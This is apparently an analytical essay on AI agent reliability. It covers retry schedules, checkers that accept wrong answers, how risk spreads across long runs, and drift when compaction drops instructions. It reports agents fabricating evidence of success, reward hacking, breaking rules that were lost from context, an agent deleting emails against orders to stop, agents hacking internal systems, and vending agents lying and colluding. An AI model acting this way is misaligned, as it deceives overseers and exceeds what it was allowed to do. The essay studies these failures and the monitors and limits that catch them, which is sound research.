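If a failed attempt suggests the task is hard, it may be better to try another task next. Suppose half the tasks on a long list have a 50% chance of success per attempt and half have a 1% chance, but nobody knows which are which. The first attempt at a task succeeds 25.5% of the time. After one failure, the chance of success on the next attempt is 17%, and after five failures it is under 3%, because nearly all tasks that remain unsolved after five attempts are hard.

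Solving each task before moving on takes an average of 2 attempts on the easy tasks and 100 on the hard ones, so 51 per solved task. Trying each task only once takes about 4 attempts per solved task (1/0.255, where 0.255 is the average of p, the chance of success per attempt), as long as untried tasks remain. The average of 1/p is never smaller than 1 divided by the average of p. Maurer, Hogg and Huberman (2014) use the same inequality in *Quantum portfolios* to show that an algorithm whose best settings are unknown should draw new settings for each attempt instead of keeping one random choice.

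The average number of attempts needed to solve a task becomes infinite if enough tasks have a success rate close to zero. As with a mixture of stopping rates, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts each can then fall like k^(−α), with α at 1 or below. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) reports an α of 0.34 for a small Llama model on programming problems and 0.12 for a coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. When α is below 1 and someone finishes each task before starting the next, the number of tasks solved grows only like t^α, where t is the total number of attempts. At α = 0.12, solving twice as many tasks would take about 320 times as many attempts.

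Meir and colleagues propose a rule called Reset-and-Discard. The agent tries every task once, drops the ones it has solved, and goes through the rest again until the budget runs out. They prove that one attempt per visit is the best choice for any mixture of difficulties. Their proof applies the restart formula to pooled data. Doing so gave a false prediction when a restart meant trying the same task again, but it works here because each new attempt draws a different task.

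The rule was tested by replaying existing records of 250 independent runs on each of 266 SWE-bench Lite issues. The agent averaged 9.9 steps per run and solved 14.4% of issues on a single attempt.

| Share of issues solved | Attempts, finishing each issue first | Attempts, Reset-and-Discard | Ratio of dollar costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,340 | 95 | 37.8 |
| 10% | 6,448 | 182 | 38.0 |
| 15% | 9,576 | 293 | 34.7 |
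| 20% | 13,044 | 536 | 25.5 |
| 25% | 16,165 | 922 | 18.1 |

Few people would try one issue 250 times before looking at the next, so these ratios overstate the practical gain. The 922 attempts in the last row correspond to roughly four rounds. Giving every issue up to four attempts before moving on would also solve about 25% of them in about 922 attempts, because the two schedules contain the same attempts in a different order. Reset-and-Discard would still solve the easy issues sooner, and it doesn't require choosing the limit of four in advance.

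Reset-and-Discard also can't reduce the total number of attempts needed to finish a fixed list, because each task needs the same number whatever the order. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the small Llama model had solved 81% with Reset-and-Discard after as many attempts as there were problems, compared with 34% when it finished each problem before starting the next. After five times as many attempts, both methods had solved 99%. Reset-and-Discard is therefore most useful when the budget will run out before all the tasks are solved, and when the tasks are about equally valuable.

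Meir and colleagues also recommend running a cheap model in rounds first, then passing only the unsolved problems to a more expensive one. In their programming tests, the small model with Reset-and-Discard cost less than two larger models that finished each problem before starting the next, but they did not report a test of the small and large models combined.

### When the check accepts wrong answers

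All the portfolio results for solvers assume that a run ends with a correct answer. Coding agents usually rely on tests, which can pass faulty code, so taking the first answer can raise the error rate. In the earlier example with runs of 10 or 1,000 steps, 40% of short runs and 10% of long ones were wrong, so a single run was wrong 25% of the time. With two copies, a short run finishes first 75% of the time, which raises the error rate to 32.5%.

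Each extra attempt is also another chance for wrong work to pass a check. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks. It succeeds half the time on 50 of them and never on the other 50. The check accepts all correct work and 5% of wrong work, and the agent retries whatever the check rejects.

| Rounds | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 3.8 | 13% |
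| 5 | 46.5 | 13.6 | 23% |
| 20 | 47.6 | 34.5 | 42% |

The last 15 rounds add about one correct solution and 21 wrong ones. If a false success does as much harm as a real one does good, the agent should stop after four rounds, since the fifth adds 1.3 correct solutions and 2.1 wrong ones. If false successes are more harmful, it should stop sooner.

Meir and colleagues simulated imperfect checks by making a perfect one err at random. With the perfect check, the small Llama model using Reset-and-Discard correctly answered 87% of 500 multiple-choice questions within 2,500 attempts. When the check accepted 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones, the share levelled off at 63%, whichever order the model used. Almost all the other questions must have left the list with a wrong answer.

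They also prove that Reset-and-Discard produces the most correct accepted answers per attempt as long as the two error rates sum to less than 1. This supports the order of attempts but gives no reason to keep making them, because the measure doesn't subtract anything for wrong answers that pass. The simulation's results may also be too favorable, because its errors are random, whereas a real test suite with a gap would accept the same bug every time, and an agent may well repeat that bug.

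A weak check can hide a heavy tail. If a check accepts 5% of wrong answers and rarely rejects correct ones, each attempt at any task has at least a 5% chance of being accepted. Even the hardest task is then marked complete within 20 attempts on average. The number of attempts no longer follows a power law, but the hardest tasks are marked complete mostly because the check accepted wrong answers.

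## Do the longest runs carry most of the risk?

Each extra step gives an agent another chance to delete the wrong file or send a message to the wrong person. If all steps were equally risky, a few very long runs could account for a large share of the harm. But the risk doesn't seem to be spread evenly. Many serious errors come early, and the kind of task can matter more than the number of steps.

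### If every step is equally risky

If each step has the same small chance p of being a harmful action, a run of n steps contains pn harmful actions on average. Any group of runs therefore accounts for the same share of the expected harm as of the total steps.

For a Pareto distribution with minimum m, the longest fraction q of runs are those above m·q^(−1/α) steps. The mean length of the runs above any point is α/(α − 1) times that point, and the mean of all runs is α/(α − 1) times m. The longest fraction q therefore takes

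q · m·q^(−1/α) / m = q^(1 − 1/α)

of all steps. With α = 1.5, the longest 1% of runs take 0.01^(1/3), or 22%, of all steps. With α = 1.1 they take 66%. For an exponential distribution the share is q·(1 + ln(1/q)), which is about 6%.

The earlier data on agents cover a similar range. The longest 1% of runs produce only about 2% of all tokens under the lognormal curve fitted to Srinivasan and colleagues' main corpus. The percentiles and totals published from Zheng and colleagues' platform logs imply that the busiest 1% of sessions made between 20% and 32% of all model calls. However, these logs count sessions rather than runs, and a person may have stepped in many times during each session.

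The calculation counts every harmful action. If only the first one in a run matters, perhaps because somebody then shuts the agent down, long runs account for a smaller share of the harm. With α = 1.5, a minimum of 10 steps per run and a one-in-1,000 chance of harm per step, the longest 1% of runs would cause about 14% of the harm instead of 22%. If harmful actions are much rarer, few runs contain two and the difference disappears.

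### Looking in at a random moment

In the same example, with a minimum of 10 steps and α = 1.5, the mean is 30 steps. One run in 1,000 lasts longer than 1,000 steps, and these runs account for 10% of all steps. If steps take equal time, someone who looks at a working agent at a random moment has a 10% chance of seeing one of them. Under this *length-biased sampling*, a run of length t is t times as likely to be in progress as a run of length 1, so the mean length of the observed runs is E[T²]/E[T]. This observed mean is twice the ordinary mean for an exponential distribution and infinite for a Pareto distribution with α at 2 or below.

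When Anthropic studied agents on its public API, the service through which other companies' programs call its models, it could not reliably group requests into sessions. It instead sampled 998,481 individual tool calls, and it warns that this overrepresents deployments that make many calls in sequence. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

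That figure is an average across actions, so it is a poor guide to the average run. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, 18% of runs with 25 tool calls would contain at least one. If they come mostly from agents whose job is to send emails, nearly all other runs contain none.

### Ord's half-life and its critics

The best-known constant-risk model of AI agents is about failure rather than harm, and it measures time by how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced time horizons, showed that agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this is because an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need. Under this model, a long task is a chain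 of subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the task. An agent with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks, and would reach 80% only on tasks of up to 19 minutes.

Under this model, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. In a Weibull model, those ratios correspond to a shape parameter between about 0.6 and 0.8, which means that the hazard (the chance of failing in the next human-minute, given success so far) falls as the task goes on.

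Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepted this in February 2026, after a new analysis of METR's data gave shapes of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With a shape of 0.6, the agent above would succeed on 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. But it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds.

As with run lengths, pooling tasks of different difficulty could produce this falling hazard, as Ord noted in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates alone can't rule out this explanation. In a model where tasks differ only by a constant multiplier on the hazard, a fitted shape of 0.6 means the shape within a task is 0.6 or more, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

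Repeated runs help distinguish these cases. If the hazard within each task is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed on one-hour tasks equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a two-hour task, because both involve two hours of exposure. The matching single task is longer than two hours if the hazard falls during a task, and shorter if it rises.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the newer of METR's two datasets, the main analysis suggested a rising hazard for nine of ten frontier models, but there was no such sign for any of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

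The test also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked an equivalent assumption by having Qwen3-8B compute chains of numbers, using a multiplication and an addition to get each number from the last. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The drop was larger for a second model. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for the second model.

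These were not agent tasks, but the result shows that the risk per step is not always fixed. The same step failed more often because it was part of a longer task. A long run could therefore be riskier than a short one from the start, without becoming riskier as it goes on.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats the time a human needs for a task as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, instead of assuming that risk accumulates over time. It explains METR's data about as well as models that make that assumption.

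None of these models gives the risk per agent step. A task that takes a person an hour may take an agent 20 steps or 500. Failure is also different from harm. A test may catch a failed fix before it does any damage, and an agent can succeed at a task by breaking a rule.

### When do runs go wrong?

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) located the decisive errors in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench. The typical failed run had 27 steps. Half of the decisive errors came by step 7, half of the runs were beyond recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a code repository silently failed at step 2. The agent built a whole website in the wrong folder and only found out at step 23, when it tried to save its work.

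A median of 7 doesn't show that the risk is concentrated at the start, because a constant chance of error per step also produces many early errors. If that chance were 9.4%, the median would be 7 and the mean 10.6. The observed mean was 11.9, so the chance per step is roughly constant among the failed runs. Across all runs it probably falls with each step, because runs that will succeed make up a growing share of those that haven't yet had a decisive error.

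The labels are also uncertain. Claude drafted them and two people checked every one, but they were judging in hindsight. Shen and colleagues measured the chance of success before and after the "first mistakes" that AI judges had marked in other failed runs, and found that it didn't drop at 66% of them.

Fabricated evidence was one harm that clearly did come late in these runs. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent invented evidence to support a false claim of success. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover, and the median start was exactly that point. Deception was therefore much more likely once a run had gone wrong.

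Errors can also cause more errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured an error rate of 3.1% after a correct reasoning step and 8.9% after a wrong one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates from a manual reading of failed agent runs that earlier errors led to later ones in roughly 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark. The effect may be weaker in newer models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes experiments on simple repeated tasks in which the effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

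Even so, the risk of failure per step can level off as a run continues. Wang and colleagues show this with a small model in their study of failed multi-agent runs. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good and some chance of recovering. If the chance of recovering is 25%, the risk of final failure climbs from zero to about 0.5% per step within ten steps and then stays there, and about 60% of runs survive 100 steps. If recovery is impossible, the risk climbs towards 3% per step and only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. In this model, the ability to recover matters far more than the number of steps already taken.

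### When do agents break rules?

Studies of rule-breaking come closer to the harm that worries supervisors, but their results conflict. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) recorded when the first violation occurred in long runs on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.6, it came before any compaction in 10 of the 12 runs with a violation, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. A violation at a random step would fall that early only 2% of the time. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the first violation came after a compaction in 20 of 21 such runs, which could reflect drift. These samples are small, but the contrast is too large to be explained by chance, so one curve of risk against step number won't fit every model.

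Making an agent work longer may increase violations for reasons other than the length of the run. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compared ordinary agents with persistent ones, which were told to complete the work and automatically prompted to continue whenever they stopped. Persistence raised the median input from 255,000 to 934,000 tokens per run and increased violations, especially bypassing restrictions. In 439 pairs of runs, only the persistent agent broke a rule. In half of those pairs, it did so before the first prompt to continue, so the pressure to finish probably mattered as well as the extra work.

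Longer runs can also appear riskier because of how their tasks are structured. Reward hacking means gaming the scoring instead of doing the work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents did this more often on longer chains of subtasks, with a jump at five. The fifth subtask was the first that the agent could not check for itself, which explains the jump better than its position does. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 models cheated without being prompted to in 30.5% of runs on general research-pipeline tasks and in 2.9% on more specialised ones. If the tasks that make cheating more likely are also long, pooled data will make length itself look risky.

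There is better evidence that risk rises after particular events. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten word games in a row with a shared memory and a hidden way to cheat. Models often needed several games to find it, and once they had cheated, they were much more likely to cheat again. *Breaking Bad* (2026) tracked an internal signal associated with a task going badly. In 85% of cheating runs, the signal was higher in the three turns before the cheat than it had been ten to twenty turns earlier. But 73% of honest runs also reached the level at which other runs cheated, so the signal is far from reliable as a warning. A long run has more time for such events, but a short run that goes badly may still be more dangerous than a long one that doesn't.

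### One early action

A single action can do all the harm in a run. In the "Alex Turner" run described earlier, Wang and colleagues count only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, as changing anything outside the agent. The long wait that followed wasted money but did no further damage. An agent that deletes a database at step 3 is a more serious case of the same kind, and the harm from the deletion does not depend on how long the agent runs afterwards.

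If every run had the same chance of one such early action and no other risk, the longest 1% of runs would cause 1% of the harm. The table shows how this share depends on the way expected harm grows with the number of steps, n.

| Expected harm in a run | Share of the longest 1%, exponential lengths | Share of the longest 1%, Pareto with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every run | 1% | 1% |
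| Grows like √n | 3% | 5% |
| Grows like n | 6% | 22% |
| Grows like n^1.25 | 8% | 46% |

In the last row, the risk per step rises by a factor of only 1.8 for every tenfold increase in run length, yet this doubles the longest runs' share of the total risk in the Pareto case. None of the studies above measures harm precisely enough to show which row is right, so even if we knew the distribution of run lengths exactly, we would still be very uncertain about how concentrated the risk is.

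Differences in supervision add to the uncertainty. On Anthropic's API, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. If complex tasks also take more steps, someone is less likely to be in a position to stop a harmful action in a long run.

### Incidents by run length

Real incidents could show whether long runs are overrepresented, but only if investigators know how long each run was. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI's agents began editing a German coding wiki in mid-May and made over 15,000 edits, but the start date and edit count don't show how long each run was. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a swarm of agents, which could make 15,000 edits in a few very long runs or in thousands of short ones.

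The same applies to the agents in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), which broke into OpenAI's systems during internal tests. The break-ins show what agents can do, but we can't tell from them whether long runs are more dangerous unless we know how many steps came before each one. METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, rates each case on how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it deceived people. The list would also help answer this question if it included the step number of the harmful action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs for investigators, and these logs would normally include the step number.

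Investigators would also need the lengths of ordinary runs, because long runs are riskier per step only if their share of incidents is larger than their share of steps. With α = 1.5, the longest 1% of runs contain about 22% of all steps, so they would cause about 22% of incidents even if every step carried the same risk.

### What a step limit buys

The simplest safeguard against long runs is to stop them after L steps. For a Pareto distribution, the limit stops a share (m/L)^α of the runs and removes a share (1/α)·(m/L)^(α−1) of the steps. The table uses a minimum of 10 steps and α = 1.5. The last column gives the share of the remaining steps that are spent on runs that the limit cuts short.

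| Limit | Runs stopped | Steps removed | Remaining steps spent on stopped runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7% | 4% |
| 215 | 1% | 14% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 21% | 13% |

The 215-step limit stops the longest 1% of runs. Without it, they would have taken 22% of all steps, but the limit removes only 14% because each run has already taken 215 steps when it stops.

The benefit of a step limit depends heavily on the tail. With α = 1.1, a limit of 1,000 steps would stop 0.6% of runs and remove 57% of steps. With exponential run lengths and a mean of 30, that limit would do practically nothing. A limit of 100 would then stop 3.6% of runs and remove only 3.6% of steps.

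These limits reduce exposure, but they reduce harm only if risk rises with the number of steps. No limit in the table would have prevented an error at step 7. The reduction also disappears if the user starts another run to finish the job, unless somebody checks the work in between.

But stopping long runs also loses useful work. The stopped runs may include the most valuable ones, since some runs are long because the task is long, not because the agent is stuck. A limit on total steps stops both kinds. The data from Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent spends trying to recover from an error instead. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, and 82% of failed runs continued after they were beyond recovery. Such a limit would spare a long run that is still making progress, but it would require detecting when a recovery has begun, which is difficult.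 The best monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested recognised only 28.8% of the runs that were already beyond recovery.

Very low step limits are already common. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A ten-step limit rules out most of the long tasks people now give coding agents.

Requiring approval for irreversible actions suits harm from a single action better than a step limit does, because it applies equally at step 3 and step 3,000. If 0.8% of an agent's actions were irreversible, 30-step runs would need about one approval for every four runs, and a 1,000-step run would need about eight. The weakness is that somebody has to recognise such actions in advance. Renaming an account is easy to reverse, so this kind of rule would probably have let it through.

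## Do agents drift unnoticed in long runs?

Agents sometimes drift in long runs without anyone noticing. The best-documented cause in recent models is compaction, which can delete a user's rule without disrupting the agent's work. Gradual changes of goal and outright breakdowns were common in tests of models from 2024 but seem rarer in newer ones.

The word "drift" covers three problems. An agent has *lost an instruction* when the instruction is no longer in its context. The sign is a forbidden action taken after a summary of the context left out the ban. An agent's *working goal has shifted* when the instruction is still there but the agent's choices increasingly serve some other purpose. For example, it may spend a growing share of its budget on the wrong things. An agent has become *incoherent* when its actions stop serving any goal, and the sign is activity that achieves nothing.

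Long runs are often attempts at hard tasks, so the useful experiments hold the task fixed and vary something else, such as whether the agent's context is compacted.

### What compaction deletes

Compaction usually starts when the context reaches 90% to 95% of the model's limit, and the model normally writes the summary itself. Zhu and colleagues counted as a compaction any sudden drop in their logs of at least 64,000 tokens from near a session's peak that did not quickly rebound. They found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7. Of all the compactions, 86.5% came in the middle of the agent's loop, with no new message from the user.

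These sessions contain far more than 9.7% of the work. Codex accounted for 1,235 of the 1,519 compactions, and its context grew by about 1,800 tokens per step. Even if each compaction removed only 64,000 tokens, that is about 35 steps of growth, so the 1,235 compactions would represent a fifth of all Codex steps. If most of those contexts had first filled to around 230,000 tokens, the share would be about 70%.

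*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* measured what the summaries leave out. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, and the first message sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. About a third of the rules therefore survived ten compactions, whereas fewer than 2% would have if every summary had dropped a third of the remaining rules. This suggests that a rule that survives the first summary is fairly likely to survive the later ones. Pooling results across models may explain part of this, because some models drop many more rules than others.

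Losing the rules hardly affected the scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, although GPT-5.4 compacted at least 15 times per run at the lower threshold and no more than twice at the higher one. Only the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored clearly worse with early compaction, on a test of reproducing research papers. An agent can recover most of what a summary omits by rereading its own files, but a rule the user typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else. In real coding sessions, summaries omitted instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

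### Does a missing rule change what the agent does?

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then several harmless tasks, and then a request that would break the rule. No model complied with the request while the full history was in context. After the history was compacted once, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Models that were never given a rule complied with the request in 47% of runs.

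The loss of the rule explains the change better than summarization in general does. A panel of AI judges checked 81 of the compacted runs to see whether the rule had survived compaction. The agent broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where it survived and in 40% of the 63 where it was lost, which is close to the rate for agents that never received the rule. It also mattered which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's, so its low rate came from what its own summaries kept.

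*The Missing Boundary* (2026) found the same pattern in other scenarios. Agents overstepped their authority in 87% of cases when the summary omitted the restrictions, but never did when they had the full context or a summary that kept the restrictions.

An organisation's own rules are the most vulnerable to compaction. In Chen's tests, it raised violations of these rules by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models tend to follow the general norms because of their training, whatever the context contains. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) explains that an ordinary summariser has no signal for which sentences are safety rules, so it condenses them at the same rate as the surrounding text.

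The 30% is not an estimate for everyday use, because each of Chen's scenarios ended with a direct request for the forbidden action and the summaries had a tight word limit. Raising that limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. The agent's program preserved the system message, so compaction had no effect on rules placed there. Putting the rule back after every compaction reduced violations to zero and took only about 47 extra tokens.

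### A lost instruction in a real inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. In screenshots and comments that Willison (2026) reproduces, the agent starts deleting emails without approval and continues through three orders to stop. Yue wrote that the size of her inbox triggered compaction, and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

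The screenshots are good evidence that the agent ignored Yue, but the explanation that it lost her original instruction is her own diagnosis, as AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) makes clear. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later comment in which Yue said she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later orders to stop.

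Compaction is still a plausible cause, partly because the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. A test that is too short to trigger compaction can't reveal a failure that compaction causes. Yue noticed within minutes because she was watching and the deletions were obvious. An agent that had lost a different rule, such as one against copying code, might have finished without anyone noticing.

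### Do summaries hide signs of failure?

Summaries can also make runs longer. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) ran agents on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified with three ways of handling old context: keeping everything, replacing old tool outputs with a short placeholder, and summarising. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 50 turns with everything kept, 44 with placeholders and 52 with summaries. For Qwen3-Coder, summaries made runs 15% longer than keeping everything did, but the share of issues solved was almost the same (53.8% with summaries, 53.4% with everything kept).

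Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries mask signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. An agent that has seen the same test fail eight times has a reason to give up, but a summary might record only that it is still working on the test. The tasks were identical in all three conditions, so task difficulty can't explain the extra turns. The proposed mechanism is less certain, because the agents may instead have repeated work that the summary left out, as the small model in the *DeLoop* experiments did when it lost the record of its last call. For Qwen3-32B, it was the placeholders that made runs longer.

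### When the goal is still in the context

An agent can also drift from a goal it can still read. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave each a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails from stakeholders then pushed each agent towards the other goal for 30 steps. The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.

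All four models drifted. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the model that profit was its only goal reduced the scores significantly.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal temporarily and then switch back. Agents drifted more after longer temporary phases, although the final test was the same. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a wrong investment in 240 runs, but after the longest phases it sometimes failed to sell shares left over from the temporary goal. The other models also drifted more by leaving old investments in place than by making new ones.

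The effect of length seems to come from the agent copying its own earlier behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with the same amount of meaningless filler, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of replies. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

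The main result did not hold for newer models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with a more explicit prompt and models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted over the 30 steps.

The newer models were less reliable when they took over a run that had already gone wrong. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and then had another model continue from its full history for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In the version with a temporary goal that lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 fully recovered. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the shares they already held.

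This matters when a stronger model takes over a weaker one's unfinished work, or when an agent continues from its own bad start. Passing on the task and the files without the old conversation might avoid the problem, though Menon and colleagues didn't test that. Their pressure test used a single drifting run from GPT-4o mini, and a similar experiment in a simulated emergency room showed that the effect depended heavily on the setting.

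Controlled tests like these don't yet cover the models of late 2026, but there are anecdotes. In October, Willison (2026) quoted a developer whose team had asked GPT-6 Astra to apply fixes from a security review. The model disabled every feature of the product and left notes to turn them back on once the fixes were done. It had apparently put security ahead of keeping the product working, which security was supposed to serve. But it may also have switched everything off as a deliberate temporary step, so this isn't a clear case of drift.

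### Running a vending machine for a year

The best-known test of incoherence has agents make easy decisions over a very long period. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agents had to order stock, fill the machine and set prices for up to 2,000 messages, which took around 25 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but it sold nothing in at least one of them.

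The breakdowns usually began when an agent treated an order as delivered on the morning of its delivery date, tried to stock the machine too early and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. In another, o3-mini stopped calling its tools correctly and typed their names as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages.

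A full context doesn't seem to be the cause. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after reaching that limit. Backlund and Petersson also report a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped, but this is weak evidence because it comes from nine model averages and is compatible with a true correlation of 0.7. A simpler explanation is that a longer run gives an agent more chances to make the initial mistake and more time to make things worse.

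Something similar happened outside a simulation in 2025, when Anthropic had a modified version of Claude run a small shop in its office. The shop lost money, and at one point the model claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Strong models have since become much better at this. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor that lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The new test takes about 2,000 turns, compared with about 75 for a typical SWE-bench Pro task, according to a slide from Andon Labs, which made both versions of Vending-Bench (AI Engineer, 2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version. A model that regularly broke down in the first few weeks could hardly have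 reached that average, though the average could hide an occasional collapse.

The reported failures have changed too. Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids while setting its record. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reports that Claude Fable 5 lied and colluded on prices but refused to commit insurance fraud. The deception and collusion are coherent, since they serve the assigned goal of making money. This behaviour may not carry over to a real business, because Fable 5 knew it was in a simulation and gave that as a reason for not paying customers.

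### Are errors in long runs more random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in a consistent way or in a different way each time. They ran the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

The total error consists of bias, which all the runs share, and variance, which differs between them. *Incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error.

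For coding tasks, incoherence was calculated from which software tests the agent's code passed. If a test fails in a share p of the runs, its error is p, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p). Suppose a task has ten tests and the agent's code fails five of them on average. If it fails the same five every time, the incoherence is zero. If each test fails in half the runs, the incoherence is 50%. The average score is the same in both cases, but in the second, another attempt has a good chance of passing a test that the first attempt failed.

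Hägele and colleagues separated length from difficulty by splitting each task's runs at their median length. The longer half had clearly higher incoherence, both on science questions, where they measured reasoning length, and on SWE-bench, where they counted actions. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, so the longer runs failed less predictably but not much more often.

This correlation doesn't prove that length causes the randomness, because early confusion could make a run both longer and more erratic. The comparison is also between whole runs, not between the beginning and end of a single run. The evidence from within runs comes from small models trained to imitate a simple optimisation procedure. Their errors became more random with every step. The frontier models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025.

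Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI systems' failures on long tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The deception in the newer Vending-Bench tests doesn't fit this expectation well. But Hägele and colleagues also warn that systematic errors could dominate when the objective is badly specified, and a score based only on money rewards lies that increase profit.

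### Why nobody notices

Much of the drift described above would be hard to see from outside. Most compactions happen while the agent is working alone, so the user may never learn that one took place, let alone read the summary.

Reading the steps one by one may not help either, because each looks reasonable compared with the last. Suppose an investment agent moves two percentage points of its portfolio into the wrong shares every quarter. After 30 quarters, 60% of the portfolio is in the wrong shares, but a monitor that flags changes of more than five points between quarters never raises an alarm. A monitor that applies the same five-point limit but compares the portfolio with the original instruction raises an alarm in the third quarter.

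The finished work can also pass every test even if the agent broke the rules. ProgramBench's tests check whether the new program behaves like the original, so a forbidden copy of the original would pass. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, argues more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

AI models cannot yet read these records reliably. The AI judges that Shen and colleagues tested rarely found the decisive step in a failed run, even though the failed runs had already been identified. By contrast, someone looking for drift has to search runs that appear to have succeeded. None of the drift experiments above measured how well people find drift in such runs.

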